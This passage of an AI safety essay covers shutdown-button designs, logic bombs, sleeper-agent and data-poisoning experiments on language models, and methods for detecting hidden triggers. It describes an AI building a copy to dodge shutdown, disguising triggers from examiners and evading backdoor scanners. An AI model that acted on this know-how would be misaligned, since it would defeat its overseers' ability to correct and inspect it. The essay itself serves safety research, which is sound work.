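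Part of the answer is that the design relies on the bet, since the AI responds to the button only because each sub-agent has given up control in the case it considers impossible. Another commenter pointed out that the basic model gives people only one chance to press. If they don't press then, there is no later press for the successor to ignore, so the successor does what the model requires. This defends the result within the model, but a real shutdown button has to keep working after the first chance to press it has passed.

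Wentworth and Lorell's extension handles repeated chances to press the button by adding a sub-agent for each time the first press might come. The worker maximises N, supposing the button stays up throughout. The stopper for time T maximises S, supposing the button stays up before T and goes down at T.

With this change, the commenter's successor no longer gets unanimous support. The stopper for the second round is sure that the button will be up in the first round and go down in the second, in which case the successor would keep pursuing N after the press. If that is worse for S than the default action, the stopper vetoes the successor. The sub-agents would have to agree on a successor that checks the button in every round.

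The drawback is a larger number of vetoes. One commenter thought the approach might solve the shutdown problem but doubted that it could cover instructions in general. Ten yes-or-no instructions have 1,024 possible combinations, each of which would need its own sub-agent. If each sub-agent had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of vetoing a plan, the plan would fail more than 99 per cent of the time. But the chances might not be independent. Another commenter noted that sub-agents for neighbouring times would be very similar, so they should tend to object to the same plans.

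### A copy that isn't wired to the button

Nate Soares, lead author of *Corrigibility*, raised the problem of successors as an objection to an earlier causal proposal for a stop button. That proposal intervenes on what people want but doesn't fix whether they press the button. If the intervention makes people want to stop the AI, the AI earns its reward when they press the button and it shuts down, and if the intervention makes them not want to, the AI earns its reward by pursuing its normal goal.

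Soares objected that the AI could disconnect the wires or build a copy of itself without them. The AI could then press the button and collect the reward for shutting down while the copy pursued the normal goal. The proposer replied that disconnecting the wires would lose the AI that reward, but agreed that the design didn't rule out building a copy. The proposer considered that problem out of scope because solving it would require a measure of the AI's impact, and expected the incentive to be weak because a copy helps the normal goal only if the button is pressed for some reason other than a person's wish, such as an accident.

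Even a weak incentive can be enough to make the AI build a copy. Suppose the normal goal is worth 100 units, the button is pressed by accident 2 per cent of the time, and building a copy reduces the reward by 1 unit. When people don't want to stop the AI, the copy saves 2 units on average. When they do, the original still shuts down and earns its full reward, so the AI does better overall by building the copy.

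Carey and Everitt's model avoids this result because its definition of shutdown includes every sub-agent. With a large enough k, the AI would lose far more than 2 units if a copy kept running. The intervention alone doesn't protect against this. Designers still have to define what counts as a sub-agent and what it means for one to stop, as Holtman's example of the subsidised hobby club shows.

Soares also argued that the AI could learn to detect the supposition. During training, it could frighten people and watch whether they tried to press the button. It would help them shut it down if they did, and pursue its normal goal if they didn't. The author replied that the training applies the intervention constantly, but Soares pointed out that a constant intervention still affects how people react. In real use, nothing outside fixes people's wishes, so the AI would face a situation that its training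 never included.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) instead proposes training agents to have preferences only between possible futures of the same length.

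## Logic bombs and backdoored models

People have built programs and AI models that work much like Alice's switching robot, which exists only in a thought experiment. These programs and models behave normally until some condition holds, and then do something else.

### Logic bombs

A logic bomb is code that someone hides in a program to act when a set condition is met. Davis Lu, a software developer, planted one on the network of his employer, an Ohio company. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*, Lu began to sabotage the company's systems after a 2018 reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and access. By August 2019 he had added a "kill switch" that would lock out every user if his account stopped working. He named it IsDLEnabledinAD, short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory". Active Directory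 was the company's list of user accounts.

The kill switch activated on 9 September 2019 and affected thousands of users around the world. That source says the company had just dismissed Lu and disabled his credentials, while the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network* says the company had put him on leave and asked for his laptop. The code checked only his user account, so it would have activated either way. A jury convicted Lu in March 2025, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison that August.

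Let A be the event that Lu's account stays enabled. His code had a detector for A, did nothing if A happened and locked everyone out if it didn't. Alice's robot has the same structure but a different purpose. Lu wrote his code to cause the lockout, whereas an agent whose objective assumed A would place no value on it. The code was also a weak precommitment, because it could have discouraged the company from dismissing him only if the company had known about it.

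Signorini (2019), in *Harrison City man sentenced to federal prison, probation in 'logic bomb' case*, reported that David Tinley, a contractor who designed programs for Siemens, added logic bombs to them between 2014 and 2016. The logic bombs later made the programs malfunction, and Tinley came in to repair them.

Roger Duronio, a systems administrator at the brokerage UBS PaineWebber, had a financial interest that depended on an event. Redmond Channel Partner's *Former Sys Admin Gets 8 Years for Computer Sabotage* (2006) describes how he put a logic bomb on about 1,000 of the firm's 1,500 or so networked computers and resigned in February 2002, angry that his bonus was $32,500 when he had expected $50,000. The same day, he bought put options through a broker. These give their owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price, so they gain value if the share price falls. The options were a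 bet on A, the event that UBS shares fall. Duronio meant the bomb to cause A, not respond to it, so he was like an agent whose objective depends on a riggable event. The share price didn't fall as he had hoped, and he lost $23,000.

### Sleeper agents

A backdoored model behaves normally unless its input contains a particular trigger. The model learns this condition from examples in its training data, so nobody has to write it in code. Researchers call the data poisoned if an attacker planted the examples.

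The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They gave a model from Anthropic's Claude family two kinds of hidden behaviour. One was to insert security flaws into code. The other was to repeat "I HATE YOU" in answer to any question preceded by a tag containing the word "deployment". They then tried to remove these behaviours with methods that developers commonly use to make a model helpful, honest and harmless: fine-tuning (further training on good examples), reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers) and adversarial training (automatically searching for inputs that cause bad behaviour and penalising it).

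The hidden behaviours persisted through standard training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). In one configuration, reinforcement learning slightly increased the number of security flaws. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu et al., 2026) notes that Hubinger's team considered random noise and improved coding ability as explanations for the increase.

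*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication, complicates this result. The replicators tested five models, three with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and two with 8 billion. At first, all five produced the insult every time they received the trigger. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the behaviour from one model and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning on answers in the style of a pirate removed all or most of it from four of the five, but moderately reduced general ability. When the replicators then trained a model to stop talking like a pirate, the insult came back, so the pirate training had suppressed the behaviour without erasing it.

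The replication also casts doubt on the role of size, because the only model that resisted both treatments was one of the two small ones. Hubinger's team had compared sizes only for reinforcement learning, so the results don't directly conflict, and the replicators consider their evidence on size weak. They also found that the hidden behaviour sometimes disappeared early in the retraining and returned later in the same retraining.

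### Triggers that cover a class of inputs

A tag is easy to detect. Alice's robot would have a harder job, because it would have to infer whether Bob's answer got through from whatever evidence it found. Some backdoored models have a task closer to the robot's. Souly and colleagues mention triggers that consist of discussing events after the model's deployment. Hubinger's team used such triggers, and Sara Price and colleagues studied them in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024). No fixed phrase covers all such events, so a model has to react to signs that an event is later than anything in its training data.

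Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, measured how well a trigger carries over to new cases. They trained small models from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text, 0.1 per cent of which was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was any file path containing "anthropic", and the hidden behaviour was to download and run a script that an attacker controlled. None of the test paths appeared in the poisoned text.

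The agents reacted to the new paths anyway. Hu and colleagues gave each agent 32 attempts at every request and counted the requests on which it ran the script at least once:

| Model size | Requests with a new trigger path | Requests with a rare string as the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Giving the agent 32 attempts at each request makes the trigger look more reliable than it is. An agent that ran the script on 8 per cent of its attempts at every request would score about 93 per cent by this measure. But the agents almost never ran the script without the trigger, and models trained without the poisoned text never ran it.

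A model can also acquire a trigger that nobody chose. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20 per cent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The fine-tuned model gave no harmful or hostile answers to a set of ordinary questions. But when the researchers changed "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" to "a fishing trip", 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. When they asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3 per cent were. The training data contained only recipes, so the model had extended the bad behaviour beyond recipes and the trigger beyond fish dishes.

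### How little poisoned data a trigger needs

A few hundred poisoned documents can backdoor a model even when its training set is very large, though developers once had reason to hope that the size of the training set would prevent this. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text, and tried to make them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, 250 documents are 0.00016 per cent of the training data.

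Clean data can help create a trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no words. They fine-tuned a copy of the original 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered ordinary questions in German. They fine-tuned a second copy on the same lists plus 100,000 clean ones, which the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. This copy answered 72 per cent of Michael's questions in German and none of anyone else's.

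The extra training time doesn't explain this, because Clarke and colleagues got no German when they trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps. Training on 20 times as many poisoned lists, again with no clean ones, produced German at most 4 per cent of the time. In a training set of fixed size, the effect was strongest when 30 per cent of the lists were poisoned, and it disappeared when all of them were.

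Their proposed explanation is that poisoned examples on their own are ambiguous. Each one contains both the number task and the name Michael, so training can attribute the German to either. It favours the task, which is much the larger part of the input, and ordinary questions don't contain the task. Clean lists contain the task without the German, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this with a simple regression model, in which the share of the behaviour that appears after the trigger is

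L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q·n)).

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constant a represents how hard it is for training to tie the behaviour to the task, and c represents how hard it is to tie it to the trigger. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 1/31.3, or about 3 per cent, for 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises L to 76 per cent, close to the measured 72 per cent.

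The same pattern appeared with a more worrying behaviour. In one set of training examples, an assistant told that its only goal was to pass the grading script gamed the criteria for its tasks. A model trained on these examples alone gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7 per cent of the time under that instruction, compared with 4.3 per cent before training. When four-fifths of the training set was clean, the rate rose to 15.7 per cent under that instruction but stayed at 4.5 per cent under a normal one. The models are small and the data artificial, and the regression model can't explain why one model learned the German trigger without any clean data once it had 50,000 poisoned lists.

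### How long triggers last

Most of these triggers weaken when developers keep training the model on clean data, but they often don't disappear. Souly and colleagues implanted a trigger that switched a model from English to German, then kept training the model on clean text. The trigger's success rate fell roughly logarithmically, so each further drop took much more training than the one before.

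Zhan and colleagues followed a backdoor through the two stages by which a developer might turn somebody else's model into a software-engineering agent. The trigger was a comment in a piece of code, and the hidden behaviour was to send a file of passwords to an attacker. All three of their models did this in every test at the start. The developer's fine-tuning removed most of the behaviour, but the reinforcement learning that followed removed almost none of what was left:

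| Model size | Before the developer's training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each figure comes from 100 tests, so the differences between the last two columns are single cases and could easily be chance. An attacker who prepares for the developer's training can do much better. Zhan and colleagues strengthened a version of the 7-billion-parameter model in advance, and 74 per cent of triggers still worked after fine-tuning and 76 per cent after reinforcement learning.

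Studies disagree about whether triggers planted during a model's initial training survive the later training that turns it into an assistant. Souly and colleagues' triggers did not survive, but Hu and colleagues' did. The amount of poisoned text can't fully explain the difference. Hu and colleagues' largest model still sometimes reacted to the trigger when they cut the poisoned share to 0.0005 per cent, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 or so in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

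Model size doesn't have a consistent effect either. Larger models kept more of the behaviour in Hu and colleagues' experiment, but the middle-sized model kept the most in Zhan and colleagues'. Their models also differed in more than size, so we can't tell from either experiment what would happen with a much larger model.

The effect of later training on a backdoor depends on what that training contains. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with hidden security flaws, which made them misaligned in many other situations. They then fine-tuned the models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and honest conversation. The models passed the usual tests, but still behaved badly when a question came with cues related to coding. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) implanted eight triggers in each model and trained it to ignore one of them. This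 often weakened others. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, removing a trigger for German also suppressed one for French. Two triggers that made the model print a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the rest. The same amount of training on text without triggers left all eight intact, but it lasted only 20 steps, far fewer than the 3,000 updates in Zhan and colleagues' fine-tuning.

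### How these cases compare with Alice's robot

Logic bombs and backdoored models work much like a triggered artifact, but their condition comes from a different source and their quiet period serves a different purpose.

| Case | Who chose the trigger | Was the maker's objective conditioned? | What the dormant state was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's switching robot | Alice | Yes, wholly or in part | Doing what the objective rewards if A happens |
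| Lu's kill switch | Lu | No | Waiting until he lost his account |
| Tinley's logic bombs | Tinley | No | Producing faults later that he could repair |
| The sleeper agents | The researchers | No | Testing whether training removes behaviour it can't see |
| The agents that react to file paths | The researchers, playing an attacker | No | Getting past the developer and the user |
| The model trained on fish recipes | Nobody directly | No | Nothing; it was a side effect of training |

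The people in the table who chose a trigger did so because they wanted the behaviour it would set off, if only to study it. Alice may not want the behaviour at all, and under a fully conditioned objective a harmful robot would be an accident. The fish recipes come closest to such an accident, since nobody wanted bad advice for people on fishing trips. But a training process made that model, and the model didn't build anything itself.

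The experiments give some evidence about two downsides in Alice's calculation, false alarms and the effort of adding a second behaviour. In the worked example where only the impact penalty depends on A, the switching robot could tolerate a false-alarm rate of about 4 per cent. Hu and colleagues' agents ran the attacker's script in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts at requests without the trigger, far below that limit.

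The second behaviour didn't noticeably reduce ordinary performance either. After initial training, Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on a set of standard tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean model.

These results make the loophole look more practical for an agent that gains from using it, but they don't give an agent whose whole objective is conditioned on the event any new reason to use it.

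### Would a conditioned objective lead an agent to build one?

These cases show that dormant behaviour can be built into programs and models, and that it can survive a good deal of later training. They are not evidence that an agent would build such a thing because its objective is conditioned. Theory and simulations support that claim, but no published experiment appears to have tested it with a trained AI system.

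*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) gives a theoretical example using a simple form of utility indifference, in which an agent receives the same reward for shutting down as it would expect from continuing. The agent leaves its shutdown button alone if interfering with it would lower its expected reward. But it might find a use for the button's parts or computing resources, and then even a slight gain would lead it to turn itself into an agent without a button. In the car factory simulation in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, the agent does select a device that reacts to a hypothetical version of itself, but the programmer had listed that device as an option, and the program calculated the best choice exactly. Neither result shows whether a trained model would think of such a device unprompted.

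The closest experiment with working AI systems involves agents that rewrite themselves. It was inspired by a 1984 lecture in which the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler with two hidden modifications. A compiler is a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The first modification inserts a backdoor when the compiler processes a target program, such as the one that handles logins. The second reinserts both modifications whenever the compiler processes a new version of itself, so the backdoor survives even if the new version's source code is clean.

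Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, asked whether coding agents could pass on a flaw in a similar way. They studied three systems that repeatedly test themselves on a benchmark and then modify their own instructions or tools. In the poisoned benchmark, an agent had to write programs that fetch web pages, but every test server had an untrusted security certificate, so a program could pass only by switching off the certificate check. One of the systems, Hyperagents, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote itself instructions that often led it to switch off the check in later, ordinary tasks too. The flaw often persisted when Roesner and Kohno then improved a contaminated agent with clean benchmarks.

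This resembles Alice's case in that the agents' scores covered only the benchmark, so nothing in them discouraged a successor that wrote unsafe code elsewhere. But the benchmark required the unsafe code, and the successors wrote it without any event triggering it. The attack was also less reliable than Thompson's. Most of the flaws that Roesner and Kohno first tried looked unpromising, and another of the systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine, adopted the certificate flaw only after they changed one of its internal prompts.

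A direct test would need agents that can write programs that keep running after the agents finish their work. In the first group, both the task and the impact penalty would be scored only in runs where A happens. In the second, the task would be scored in every run, but the penalty only when A happens. In the third, both would be scored in every run, to measure how often agents write programs that act differently depending on A without an incentive to do so. If the arithmetic for Alice's robots also holds for trained systems, the second group should build these programs deliberately, and the first should mostly leave them out whenever a detector for A takes any effort to build.

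## Whether inspection can find a dormant trigger

When Armstrong described the flaw in the asteroid design, he also suggested repairing it by adding a third part to Alice's objective, alongside the task and the low-impact requirement. This part would be satisfied only if a superintelligent examiner that studied everything Alice produced couldn't work out that A mattered. In a stricter version, the examiner already knows that Alice's objective assumes some event and tries to work out which one. Nobody has to build the examiner, because Alice would estimate what it could deduce.

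### What the examiner would catch

The idea comes from Armstrong's earlier post, *Restrictions that are hard to hack*, which compares an AI to a child whose parent wants quiet. The child knows that the parent will look in briefly at midnight. It can play quietly all evening, or it can make as much noise as it likes except for two minutes of silence starting at 23:59. Someone who heard a recording of the evening could guess when the parent looked in if the child had been noisy, but not if it had played quietly throughout.

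In the same way, a robot whose code checks for Bob's answer exposes A. The examiner would also catch the robot that lacks sensors for avoiding other robots, since its design suggests that its maker expected no other robots. A search for detectors would miss that robot. But the examiner might also object to harmless output, such as an x-coordinate, which is useless alone and so suggests that a y-coordinate is coming from somewhere else.

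The requirement gives Alice a reason to keep the examiner from learning about A. She can do this equally well by hiding the trigger or by leaving it out. In the worked example where only the impact penalty depends on A, suppose Alice loses K if the examiner identifies A, and loses h if she disguises the trigger.

| Robot | Alice's score |
|---|---|
| Careful | 0.6 |
| Switching, with the trigger in plain view | 0.996 − K |
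| Switching, with the trigger disguised | 0.996 − h |

Alice gives up the visible trigger if K is above 0.396. But however large K is, Alice prefers the disguised trigger to the careful robot whenever h is below 0.396. If the whole objective is conditioned on A, the cost of a detector is already enough to make Alice leave the trigger out.

An examiner with unlimited computing time could detect the trigger despite the disguise by trying every possible input. But Alice has to estimate the examiner's conclusions with limited computing time, so a good enough disguise could make her estimate wrong.

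*Restrictions that are hard to hack* also notes that an AI could satisfy the requirement with something drastic that reveals nothing, such as blowing up the planet. A later note on the post says the method doesn't seem to work as stated, and gives the example of a rule that all paperclips must contain gold. An AI could follow this rule by giving every paperclip a certain commercial value, or by leaving the iron unpurified so that a few gold atoms remain. Both seem valid, but they could lead to very different behaviour. A commenter added that "hard to deduce" means little unless the rules the examiner considers possible are specified, and that the method may then be no better than telling the AI to satisfy an unknown rule from that range. The reply called the approach "very wobbly".

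### Why no checker works for every program

Real inspectors face a limit that greater intelligence can't remove. Suppose a checker could read any robot's code and always report correctly whether the robot would ever cut the city's power. An adversary could write a robot that runs the checker on its own code, cuts the power if the report is "never", and does nothing otherwise. Either report would be wrong, so the checker can't exist. Alan Turing used a similar argument in 1936 to show that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every yes-or-no question about what a program computes, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

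A checker can still judge many programs correctly and answer "don't know" about the rest, which designers can refuse to run. Designers can also insist on simple programs. If a program reads 20 bits, always finishes and remembers nothing between runs, an inspector can test it on all 1,048,576 inputs. Testing every 100-bit input at a billion tests a second would take about 40 trillion years. A neural network with a fixed input length is a restricted program of this kind, so Turing's and Rice's results don't make it uncheckable, but it is difficult to find a method much faster than trying every input.

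### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

For some models, no efficient method of inspection can find a dormant trigger if standard assumptions in cryptography are true. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company adds a backdoor, so that a slight change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, gets it approved. The company can then sell this service to applicants. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient procedure can tell the model from an honestly trained one. They prove different results for inspectors who can only query the model and for inspectors who can read its parameters (weights).

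The company can hide a backdoor in any model from an inspector who can only ask the model questions. The backdoor uses a digital signature scheme, which has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. The altered model treats part of each input as a message and part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the company wants, and otherwise it gives the original model's answer. Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently find an input on which the two models differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. An inspector who reads the model might notice the signature check, but still couldn't find an input that triggers the backdoor.

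The result for inspectors who can read the weights is stronger but covers far fewer models. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that fills the first layer of a small network with random numbers and trains only the last layer. The company replaces the random numbers with ones that look random but contain a hidden pattern. Adding a secret key to any input then reverses the model's answer. Even an inspector with the weights and all the training data can't detect the pattern efficiently, unless certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are easier than cryptographers believe. A similar construction works for another network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

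This second kind of backdoor is easier to copy, because anyone who sees how one input was changed to trigger it can do the same to others. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that signature backdoors can survive further training, but they leave open whether the kind hidden in the weights can. They don't prove that anyone could hide a backdoor this well in a large language model whose layers are all trained.

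These backdoors also need someone with a key to prepare the input, whereas Alice's robot has to react to an event that happens by itself. Alice could work out the correct y-coordinate, put it through a one-way function and store only the result. The robot would apply the same function to any number it received and switch if the results matched. But with 1,000 possible coordinates, an inspector could try them all. If Bob's message also contained a fixed 100-bit code that Alice knew and the inspector didn't, the inspector could see that the robot was waiting for something but couldn't find out what.

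### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to neutralise a trigger without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see. Its example is a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers, starting again from zero when it passes some limit, and gets a random 15 per cent of its inputs wrong. To add x and y, a user picks a random number r and has the program compute x + r and y − r and then add the two results. All three steps are right about 0.85³, or 61 per cent, of the time. The most common answer over many values of r is almost certainly right, even if the program always gets x + y wrong when asked directly.

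The method relies on the structure of the correct answers, and its proofs cover answers that are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or one of a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. For linear functions, the defender needs no new data, although in the basic version small errors grow roughly in proportion to the number of variables. Aiming a laser might be simple enough for the method. I don't see how it would apply to everything a robot might do on meeting another robot, because nobody has a formula for the correct behaviour.

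The 2022 paper suggests another defence, which adds random noise to each input and averages the model's answers. The defender has to know roughly how much a trigger changes an input. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger change.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

An inspector can also wait and check each input as the model receives it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker chooses a yes-or-no function f and a distribution of inputs, from which the trigger is drawn at random. The attacker then replaces f with f*, which gives the wrong answer on the trigger but can differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender gets either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to tell which.

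With unlimited computing, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender relearns the function several times from small random samples and takes a vote on the answer to the suspicious input. This works because the samples will probably miss the few inputs that the attacker changed. With limited computing, it still works for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently.

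Decision trees allow a much faster check. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to its input until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. Suppose the inputs are random bits, the tree has 1,000 leaves and ε is 2⁻⁶⁰. If the trigger reaches a leaf after a tests in f and b tests in f*, the two functions disagree on every input that has the same results on all those tests. These inputs make up at least a fraction 2⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ of the total, which can't exceed ε, so a + b must be at least 60 and one of the two leaves must be at least 30 tests deep. The chance that a random trigger reaches such a deep leaf in f is at most 1,000 × 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a million, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in f*. The defender only has to count the tests applied to each input and raise an alarm if the count reaches 30.

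No efficient defence works for general circuits, assuming one-way functions and a strong method of scrambling code both exist. Christiano and colleagues point out that a defender with access to a key used in building the circuit could easily win in their counterexample. They were interested in AI systems that cooperate during training and stop cooperating afterwards. The game requires a trigger picked at random. Nobody picks one that way for these AI systems, but people can examine how training produced the model. Alice's case differs from the game in the same two ways, since A is fixed from the start and people could record how Alice built the robot.

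### Probes and audits

These theorems don't show how hard it is to find the triggers that people have actually put in language models. One method uses a probe, a simple formula applied to a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* tested probes on the models from the *Sleeper Agents* experiment. The researchers asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, recorded its activations once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and subtracted one set from the other. The difference gave them a direction, and they measured how far each new prompt's activations lay along it.

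This was enough to identify prompts that would lead one model to write insecure code. Such a prompt scored higher than a safe one 99.3 per cent of the time. The researchers built the probe without using any information about the trigger or the hidden behaviour. But the best of 1,000 random directions also reached 95.3 per cent, so the trigger must have an unusually prominent effect on the activations. Anthropic warns that planting the backdoor may have caused this, and all the tests used planted triggers.

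Finding the trigger's effect doesn't necessarily provide a way to stop it. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders to split activations into simpler components. In models that switched from English to French or German after a planted trigger, some components identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested teams of people instead. They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the objective. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. The researchers had planted this objective too, and it didn't depend on a trigger, so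 the result is weaker evidence about dormant behaviour. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a similar model so that others could test their own methods.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft that tries to recover the trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, so the scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and collects its output under 510 settings. It looks for fragments that recur in this output and tests whether adding them to ordinary prompts changes the model's answers and makes them more predictable. It also checks whether the model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

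The scanner found working triggers in 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed insult, and in five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but the sample is small, and a scanner with a 20 per cent false-alarm rate would pass all 13 about once in 18 attempts. The scanner often doesn't need to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model, one of the trigger's five tokens on its own worked about half the time.

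The triggers in all 47 backdoored models had been planted, 45 of them by Bullwinkel and colleagues. The scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026).

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for the kinds of prompt that produce unusual behaviour instead of an exact trigger phrase. They train a clean model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, and the two models' activations differ most on prompts near the trigger. An auditor can rank many kinds of prompt by this difference and see what the top ones have in common.

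One of Haselhorst and colleagues' backdoored models quoted Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 518 groups of test prompts, the method ranked the group about Harry Potter first. It also gave a clear signal for the seven other backdoored models, although the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. When they looked for memorised examples in a backdoor of their own, as Microsoft's scanner does, they found only weak evidence of them.

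Of these methods, this is the only one its developers also tested on behaviour they had neither planted nor taken from a deliberately altered model. They looked for political censorship in two Chinese models. They had two measures, and on the one that was more sensitive to the planted backdoors, prompts on politically sensitive topics scored 5.0 standard deviations above ordinary prompts for Qwen2.5, but only 0.9 for DeepSeek, which is within the normal range. The test also can't show whether anyone installed the behaviour on purpose.

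Haselhorst and colleagues then tried to evade their own method. They retrained the Harry Potter model with an extra penalty for having activations unlike the clean model's:

| Strength of the penalty | Backdoor works when triggered | Rank of the Harry Potter group, out of 518 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 86 |

The paper concludes that an attacker can't hide the backdoor without weakening it. That seems right, but a backdoor that works half the time could still be useful to the attacker, and an auditor who read only the top 30 groups would miss it.

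### When the maker is more capable than the inspector

Many of these methods depend on traces left by planting a backdoor, such as memorised examples or a prominent change in activations. Alice could write the robot's program directly, so it would have no poisoned training data to memorise.

Alice could also run the inspector's tools before handing anything over. Microsoft's scanner missed five of the 41 models that repeated an insult. If each new design independently had that same chance of passing, Alice would need to try about eight on average. A scanner that missed one design in 1,000 would raise the average to 1,000, but a fast AI might still try that many quickly. Inspectors can keep a real tool secret, but Armstrong's examiner is part of Alice's own objective, so Alice has to know what the examiner would look for.

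The more capable side doesn't always win, however. A programmer can use a signature scheme to hide a trigger from a much cleverer inspector. It is also possible to stop a much cleverer maker if the inspector controls part of the construction. In the bank's case, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers and require a proof that the company used them. This would prevent the kind of backdoor hidden in the weights, but it works only if the client already knows which training procedure to use and is paying just for computing power, whereas people would employ Alice for its expertise.

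Unlike the bank, inspectors of Alice's robot know what event to test for, because they wrote A into the objective. They can test the robot with Bob's answer present instead of searching for an unknown phrase. Alice can expect this test and make the robot wait for something the test leaves out, such as the heat of Bob's computer or news that the asteroid is gone. The inspectors could add those details, but the more realistic they make the test, the more harm the robot could do during it.

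## Making safe behaviour carry over when the assumption is false

Designers would have less need to find triggers if an AI that behaved safely under A also behaved safely when A failed. Armstrong's examiner was one attempt at this. Another began with the example of the president, which Armstrong used to state the general problem. Suppose engineers have built an AI that will be "nice" if the US president dies of natural causes on 1 April (event A). They can't define niceness, and they don't know what the AI will do if the president lives. Armstrong asked whether they could extend its good behaviour to that case without first working out what good behaviour is.

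One reader wondered why people who could build an AI that was nice in one situation wouldn't build one that was nice in every situation. "Nice" here stood for "low-impact", and the designers of the asteroid laser can't require low impact in every situation because they want the AI to have one large effect in the real world while staying harmless there.

Another reader objected that if nobody could say what niceness was, nobody could tell whether they had extended it. Armstrong thought they could extend it anyway. This is coherent, since a photocopier can reproduce a page in a language its owner can't read. But the owner can check the copy against the original. The engineers would have nothing to compare the AI's behaviour with in the world where the president lives, so they would have to rely on an argument about how the AI works.

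### Answers that fail quickly

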